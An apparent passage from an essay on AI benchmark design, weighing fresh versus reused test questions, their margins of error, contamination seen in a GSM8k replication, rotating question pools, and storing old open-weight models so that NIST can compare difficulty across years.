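With 200 questions, a four-point lead could easily be luck. Comparisons between years are even less reliable, because each year's model answers a different set of questions. The 7.8-point error is correct only if the new questions are drawn from the same population as the old ones. If the writers made them slightly harder each year, the error would be larger.

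The fixed test is more precise, but reuse may raise its scores. Its standard error is 1.3 points with 1,000 questions, compared with 2.8 for a 200-question test. It therefore remains more accurate on average unless reuse raises its scores by more than √(2.8² − 1.3²), or about 2.5 points.

In most Kaggle contests, tuning raised scores by less than a point, so it should add less than a point on a secret test with limited attempts for some time. When researchers replicated the GSM8k mathematics test, whose questions were public, some models scored up to eight points lower on the new version. If the developer can read the questions, 200 fresh ones may therefore be the better choice despite the wide margin of error. The GSM8k researchers kept only 57% of their new problems after checking them, and at that rate an evaluator would have to write about 350 to get 200.

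The evaluator could also keep 1,000 questions in use, replace 200 of them each year, and publish the retired ones so outsiders could look for mistakes before the whole test ends. It could then compare each model's scores on the 200 new and 800 old questions to check for overfitting or contamination. The margin of error on the difference is about six points, so a single year's comparison would reveal only severe cases.

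Late scoring is the best protection against tuning, but it can't help anyone decide whether to release a model next month. It also needs questions hard enough that the test doesn't become saturated before the last year. A closed model runs on its developer's servers, so the developer receives the questions even if the scores are withheld, and could train its 2029 model on questions it received in 2027.

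Storing old models may be easier than keeping test questions secret. NIST could store copies of leading open-weight models each year and run all of them on every new set of questions, as Cornell did with SMART. It would then be testing every model on questions written after the model was finished, and could use the old models' scores to tell whether this year's questions were harder than last year's. Companies with closed models would have to keep their old versions running for NIST, which would cost them money, and nothing currently obliges them to do it.
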